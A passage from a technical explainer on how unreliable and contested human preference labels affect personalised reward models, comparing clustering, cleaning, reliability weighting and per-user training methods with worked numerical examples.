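### People who fit no group

Agarwal and colleagues' proof that their clustering is correct requires far more labels than the 38 in the earlier example, because the algorithm must discover the groups and place every annotator correctly. For 1,000 annotators, two options, a 5% risk of any mistake and a margin of 0.1 between clusters on the paper's scale, the formula gives about 4,000 shared items per person, multiplied by a constant that the proof doesn't specify. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a developer might need far fewer labels, but a few dozen per user may well be too few to find groups that differ only slightly.

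The number of groups can also grow quickly. If people differ on five qualities, such as length and formality, and each person leans one way or the other on each, there are 32 possible combinations, and a thousand annotators would average about 31 per combination. With ten qualities there are 1,024 combinations, so a typical annotator might have no match. A developer could instead compare people on one quality at a time. Ana's choices about length would need to match only those of other people who like brevity, whatever they think about tone. This requires pairs that differ in a single quality, which the developer could produce by having a model rewrite one reply.

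Some people's tastes may still be unrelated to anyone else's. Peer prediction would pay them nothing for labels that depend on taste, the same as Cal. The clustering algorithm would put them in whichever cluster fit best, and a developer who checked their agreement with that cluster would probably conclude that they were careless. Golden questions and repeated items could still tell them apart from Cal, since neither check requires someone who shares their taste.

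## What unreliable labels do to a personalised reward model

No check catches every bad label, so some reach the training data. They do more damage to a personalised reward model than to a shared one, because the personalised model averages over fewer labels.

Suppose Ana and four other people who like brief replies all label the same pair. Each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, as it would if everyone guessed on 40% of items. The majority is right when at least three of the five labels are right:

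10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The majority label is right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for Ana's own label. Training a shared reward model on all five labels has a similar effect without a vote, because the few wrong labels change the score less than the many right ones.

A personalised model can average over Ana's own labels instead. If she always wants the brief reply and five of her labels concern length, their majority is also right 94% of the time. But she may not have given five labels about length. PRISM participants gave about 49 scores each, and those had to cover length, tone, formality and everything else they cared about. The model has an 80% chance of learning the right preference from one label about length, a 90% chance from three, and a 98% chance from nine.

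Averaging labels across people only removes errors that differ from person to person. If all five annotators pick the longer reply without reading, the majority label is wrong. A shared model passes that mistake on to every user, while a mistake in the labels for one user's personalised model mostly affects that user.

Noisy labels also limit how far training can safely move a model from its starting point. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. When the comparisons were unreliable, training needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the penalty prevented the large changes that would have improved it. The experiment didn't involve personalisation, but if the starting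 model already writes what most people like, such a penalty would probably hurt users with unusual preferences more than others. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a 10-percentage-point increase in label noise lowered a model's win rate by tens of points.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Suppose Ana has a fixed preference on every pair but departs from it 10% of the time. If she labels a pair twice, the labels match when she follows her preference both times or departs from it both times:

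0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

She therefore matches her own earlier label 82% of the time. A model that represented her preferences perfectly would predict 90% of her labels, and no model could do better, because nothing in a pair shows whether she will label it wrongly. With enough labels, a model could still learn her preferences perfectly.

A developer who knows only the match rate m can work backwards:

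ceiling = (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2

The ten people who judged chatbot replies again after three days matched their first answers 68% of the time. The formula turns that match rate into a ceiling of 80% on the share of their labels a model can predict. It assumes that people are equally likely to waver on every pair. If they waver more on some pairs, the ceiling is lower, though never below the match rate. Someone who is certain about half the pairs and chooses at random on the rest has a match rate of 75%. The formula gives a ceiling of 85%, but no model can predict more than 75% of that person's labels. For the ten people, the ceiling is therefore somewhere between 68% and 80%.

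Noisy test labels also make good models look worse and make the differences between them look smaller. Suppose Ana's labels depart from her real preference 10% of the time. If a model is right about that preference on a fraction *a* of pairs, its measured accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8*a*. A perfect model scores 90%, one that is right on 80% of pairs scores 74%, and one that guesses scores 50%. If her labels depart from her preference 20% of the time, a real improvement of 10 points shows up as only 6.

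### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting individual users' choices. They used one dataset of human labels and two with simulated users:

- TL;DR contains labels from OpenAI's project on summarising Reddit posts. They used the five annotators who had labelled the most.
- P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.
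- PersonalLLM comes from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, who used existing reward models to stand in for people.

| | TL;DR | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 people | 6 simulated | 8 simulated |
| Items on which any user disagrees | 49% | 100% | 87% |
| Items on which at least 30% of users reject the majority's choice | 27% | 98% | 16% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority label | 81–87% | 51–59% | 33–93% |

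In PersonalLLM, one simulated user agrees with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. Screening annotators by their agreement with the majority would remove this user first, even though the simulated labels contain no careless mistakes.

The next table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice with the largest training set for each dataset. "Retrieval" means giving a language model the user's three most relevant past choices. Variational preference learning summarises a person's choices as a set of hidden numbers, and group preference optimisation trains an extra module to infer a person's preferences from a few examples.

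| Method | TL;DR | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no training on these users | 65% | 51% | 62% |
| Retrieval | 49% | 48% | 51% |
| One shared model | 64% | 49% | 74% |
| One model that also sees the user's identifier | 61% | 50% | 72% |
| Variational preference learning | 64% | 62% | 74% |
| Group preference optimisation | 59% | 51% | 81% |
| A separate model for each user | 62% | 80% | 86% |
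| Personalised model with a two-part loss | 68% | 86% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36% between methods, which matches the gap on P-SOUPS between the two-part loss and the model that sees an identifier. On the human labels, the best method beat the shared model by only 4 points and the untrained model by only 3.

They also warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They measured this with RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. The starting model got 92% of the safety items right. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models for each user got 82%, while the shared model and the model that saw identifiers each got 70%. Reasoning fell from 84% to 77% with separate models and to 58% with the shared one. Personalisation therefore can't be the main cause of the drop,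 because training on P-SOUPS labels lowered scores with or without it, and the drop was smaller when each user had a separate model. After training on TL;DR, the separate models scored 93% on safety, slightly above the starting model.

### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by what they call the room for personalisation, the gap between how well a non-personalised model predicts people's choices and how consistent those people are. The gap is small when everyone wants the same reply, because a non-personalised model is enough, and also when people often contradict themselves, because a personalised model can't predict them well either.

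On P-SOUPS, the majority label matches each user only 51–59% of the time, and the simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a personalised model could gain 41 to 49 points. On TL;DR, the majority label matches each annotator 81–87% of the time. Nobody measured these annotators' consistency, but Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, which would leave at most 3 to 9 points to gain. The results fit these estimates, as the best method beat the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS and by 4 on TL;DR.

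The estimate for TL;DR is rough because the figure of 0.9 is based on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of survey reliability that isn't on the same scale as a match rate or a model's accuracy. If these annotators were as inconsistent as the ten people who compared chatbot replies, the ceiling would be at most 80%, which would seem to leave no room for personalisation to help. But the majority label includes the annotator's own vote, which inflates agreement. If five people clicked at random, each would still match the majority 69% of the time. A developer who wants to know whether personalisation is worthwhile should therefore leave the person's own vote out of the majority and ask people to label some items twice.

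### Why perfectly consistent users flatter the methods

Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 prompts, each with eight replies from strong language models, and had ten reward models score every reply. A simulated user's score for a reply is a weighted average of these ten scores:

user's score = w₁ × (score from model 1) + … + w₁₀ × (score from model 10)

Each simulated user has different weights, so a developer can create thousands of users with different tastes. But the weights never change and the formula has no randomness, so a simulated user always gives the same answer to the same question. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that these users do not faithfully represent human behaviour. The researchers offer the simulated users as a demanding test for new methods, since collecting enough human labels throughout development is often impractical.

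The test is useful for checking whether a method can learn differing tastes. But it makes every successful method look better than it would with people, partly because a method can score up to 100%. If the P-SOUPS users had gone against their own preferences on 20% of the test items, the best method's 86% would have fallen to 72%, while the 50% would have stayed the same. The gap would have shrunk from 36 points to 22, even with perfect training labels.

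Error-free training labels also make a small sample look more informative than it would be if some labels were wrong. Dong and colleagues tested the methods on new PersonalLLM users with little data. With 30 labels from a new user, group preference optimisation reached 83%, close to the 85% that separate models reached with the full dataset. If a person gave 30 labels with a 20% error rate, about six would be wrong, and the method would be unable to identify them.

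Perfectly consistent labels may also affect which method performs best. A separate model for each user learns only from that user's labels, so that user's mistakes should harm it most. Separate models beat the shared model by 31 points on P-SOUPS and 12 on PersonalLLM, but lost to it by 2 points on TL;DR, the only dataset with human labels. The TL;DR annotators also disagreed with each other less, so noise is only one possible reason for the reversal.

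### Sharing data across people

The two-part loss in the table comes from Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. They represent each user by a list of numbers, which is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal offset. The model uses each label twice, once with the user's own representation and once with only the shared part, as if it didn't know who had made the choice:

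loss = α × (loss with the user's representation) + (1 − α) × (loss with the shared part only)

The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. With α = 1, the model is trained only to predict what each known user chose, and with α = 0, it is an ordinary shared model. At values in between, the second term keeps the model from fitting any one person's labels too closely.

The test used 23,292 comparisons of Reddit summaries by ten annotators. An ordinary shared model predicted 60.3% of the same annotators' later test labels. The personalised model predicted 58.6% with α = 1 and 61.7% with α = 0.5, so knowing who gave each label helped only when the model also learned from everyone together.

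However, the gain may have little to do with individual taste. For annotators who were not in the training data, the model could use only the shared part, yet its accuracy rose by the same amount, about 1.5 points, from 59.2% to 60.7%. The extra term may simply have made the model better at predicting what people in general prefer.

A simplified calculation shows how sharing can correct one person's mistakes and override another person's taste. Suppose people choose brief replies 75% of the time overall. To estimate how often one user wants brevity, a developer adds ten imaginary labels at that average rate to the user's own labels:

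estimate = (own brief choices + 10 × 0.75) / (own labels + 10)

| User | Own labels | Own labels alone | Estimate with sharing | Prediction with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who has slipped three times | 2 brief, 3 detailed | 40% brief | 63% brief | Brief, which is right |
| Ben, who has slipped once | 1 brief, 4 detailed | 20% brief | 57% brief | Brief, which is wrong |
| Ben, with twice as many labels | 2 brief, 8 detailed | 20% brief | 47.5% brief | Detailed, which is right |

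Sharing information across users protects Ana's estimate from an unlucky batch of labels, but Ben needs about twice as many labels before his estimate reflects his preferences. The two-part loss doesn't use this formula, but it pulls users' estimates towards the average in a similar way.

The same thing happened to the most unusual user in PersonalLLM, who matched the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted 35% of this user's choices, a model trained with the two-part loss 57%, and a separate model 71%. For another user, sharing raised accuracy from 73% with a separate model to 88%. An average over users would hide this difference between them. Group preference optimisation did best for the unusual user, at 81%, but predicted fewer than half the choices of two other users.

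Sharing can also fail when users' labels mostly contradict each other, because the model needs a lot of data to learn whose labels to ignore for each user. With only 1,000 training comparisons from P-SOUPS, the two-part loss reached 55% and separate models reached 74%. With 10,000, the two-part loss reached 83% and separate models reached 79%.

The pull towards the average helps with Cal, who clicks at random, because a typical user's preferences are a better guess at his than random clicks are. But the model pulls Ben in the same way. A developer who had given both of them some items twice could pull Cal strongly and Ben only a little.

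### Removing contested labels

Developers can also change the labels before or during training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most consistently successful one scored both replies with six reward models and removed a label if more than half of the models gave the rejected reply the higher score. Removing suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average score of the trained model's replies from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal lowered it to 3.2.

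Some of the items this method removes are no loss. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect items from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as simple greetings and vague questions, on which people may have no preference to report. But they also found correct labels among the suspect items. They note that without known right answers, nobody can count how many good labels a method wrongly removes.

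Those wrongly removed labels would often belong to people like Ben. If most of the six reward models favour brevity, the method removes his choices of detailed replies and keeps the occasional labels where he chose a brief reply by mistake. Zollo and colleagues use disagreement between reward models to simulate differences in taste, while this method treats a label that most of them reject as a mistake. The improvement Yeh and Li measured doesn't show which interpretation is right, because they judged the trained models with GPT-4o and another reward model, which apply one standard to everybody. Scores could therefore rise even as the model became worse for Ben.

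A developer could instead remove every item on which people disagree. This treats both sides equally, but it deletes the labels that distinguish Ana from Ben, so a personalised model would learn that they want the same thing. The model would then be worse for anyone who cares about getting outputs that suit their taste, including people in the majority.

It can be a bad idea for a shared model as well. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies for toxicity and other qualities. They then trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how far toxicity fell compared with an untrained model.

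| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Having less data may partly explain the last result, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies. But the amount of data can't easily explain why averages did so much better than majority ratings, because both give one rating per reply. An average keeps some of the minority's opinion, which a majority rating discards. The earlier summarisation project also gained nothing by removing annotators with low agreement.

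### Down-weighting contested labels

A gentler option is to keep contested labels but let them count for less. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, first estimates each annotator's reliability and the most likely true label together, much as Dawid and Skene did. It drops pairs that it classifies as ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

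weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

H measures how evenly the votes are split, with more reliable annotators' votes counting for more. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and λ sets how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight can't fall below 0.5, even when the vote is evenly split.

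The method's larger effect comes from the pairs it drops. It treats 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under a simple vote. In one test, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. It still reached 37.5% without the weights, but only 35.8% without the reliability estimates. So most of the benefit came from relabelling and removing pairs, and the method has some of the same drawbacks as other kinds of removal.

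Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, though they say this is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. Ben still loses influence because of his taste, as he did under Dawid and Skene's method. People with few labels can lose influence too. In MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly went to annotators who had labelled too few items for the method to estimate their reliability well, and many users of a personalised model would also label too few. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so the researchers grouped labels by their position in each item's list, and those scores may not describe individual people.

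The method that Cao and colleagues propose goes further, because it can turn a label around. It combines the annotator's estimated reliability with the model's own prediction to work out the probability that a label is correct. Suppose the model gives the brief reply a 90% chance of being better, and Ben, with an estimated reliability of 60%, chooses the detailed one:

P(Ben's label is correct) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.14

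Training then counts his label as 14% of a vote for the detailed reply and 86% of a vote for the brief one. This is a sensible correction if Ben clicked the wrong button, but if he meant his choice, training now treats his preference for detail as evidence for brevity. With the 227 annotators in MultiPref, the method raised a model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, but that test again measures general quality, not whether each annotator got what they wanted.

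### Keeping labels with the annotator's identity

The third option is to keep contested labels and record who gave them. Ali and colleagues kept every rating but didn't give the model the raters' identities. Their result therefore supports keeping disagreement in the data, but it doesn't show that a model can serve each person better.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain what a model loses without identities. They want a single model that gives people the highest average satisfaction, and they prove that anonymous labels can't reveal which replies would do that. In one of their examples, three equally large groups score summaries as follows:

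| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but by the Bradley-Terry formula they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so ordinary training on pooled labels ranks them first. Training favours this length, which only one group prefers and only slightly, because a comparison records which summary someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

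With only pairs of labels from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. But in direct training of a single model, the only kind of loss that reliably leads to the best model uses just the items on which all groups agree, even when every group has labelled every item. To learn from the items groups disagree on as well, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each group or person, which takes more computing and storage.

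A developer who wants personalisation needs those individual scores anyway. If the developer records who gave each label, Ben's choices of detailed replies train his model and have little effect on Ana's. People whose own labels are poor or few risk getting a badly fitted model. Cal would get an assistant fitted to random clicks, and a careful newcomer with three labels could get one fitted to one mistake. Someone who always picks the longer reply to save time would get long replies from then on.

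The developer can protect some of these users without comparing their tastes with anyone else's. If Cal's answers to repeated items match only half the time, the developer can give Cal the shared model until better labels are available. Ben's answers would match far more often, so he could keep his own model.
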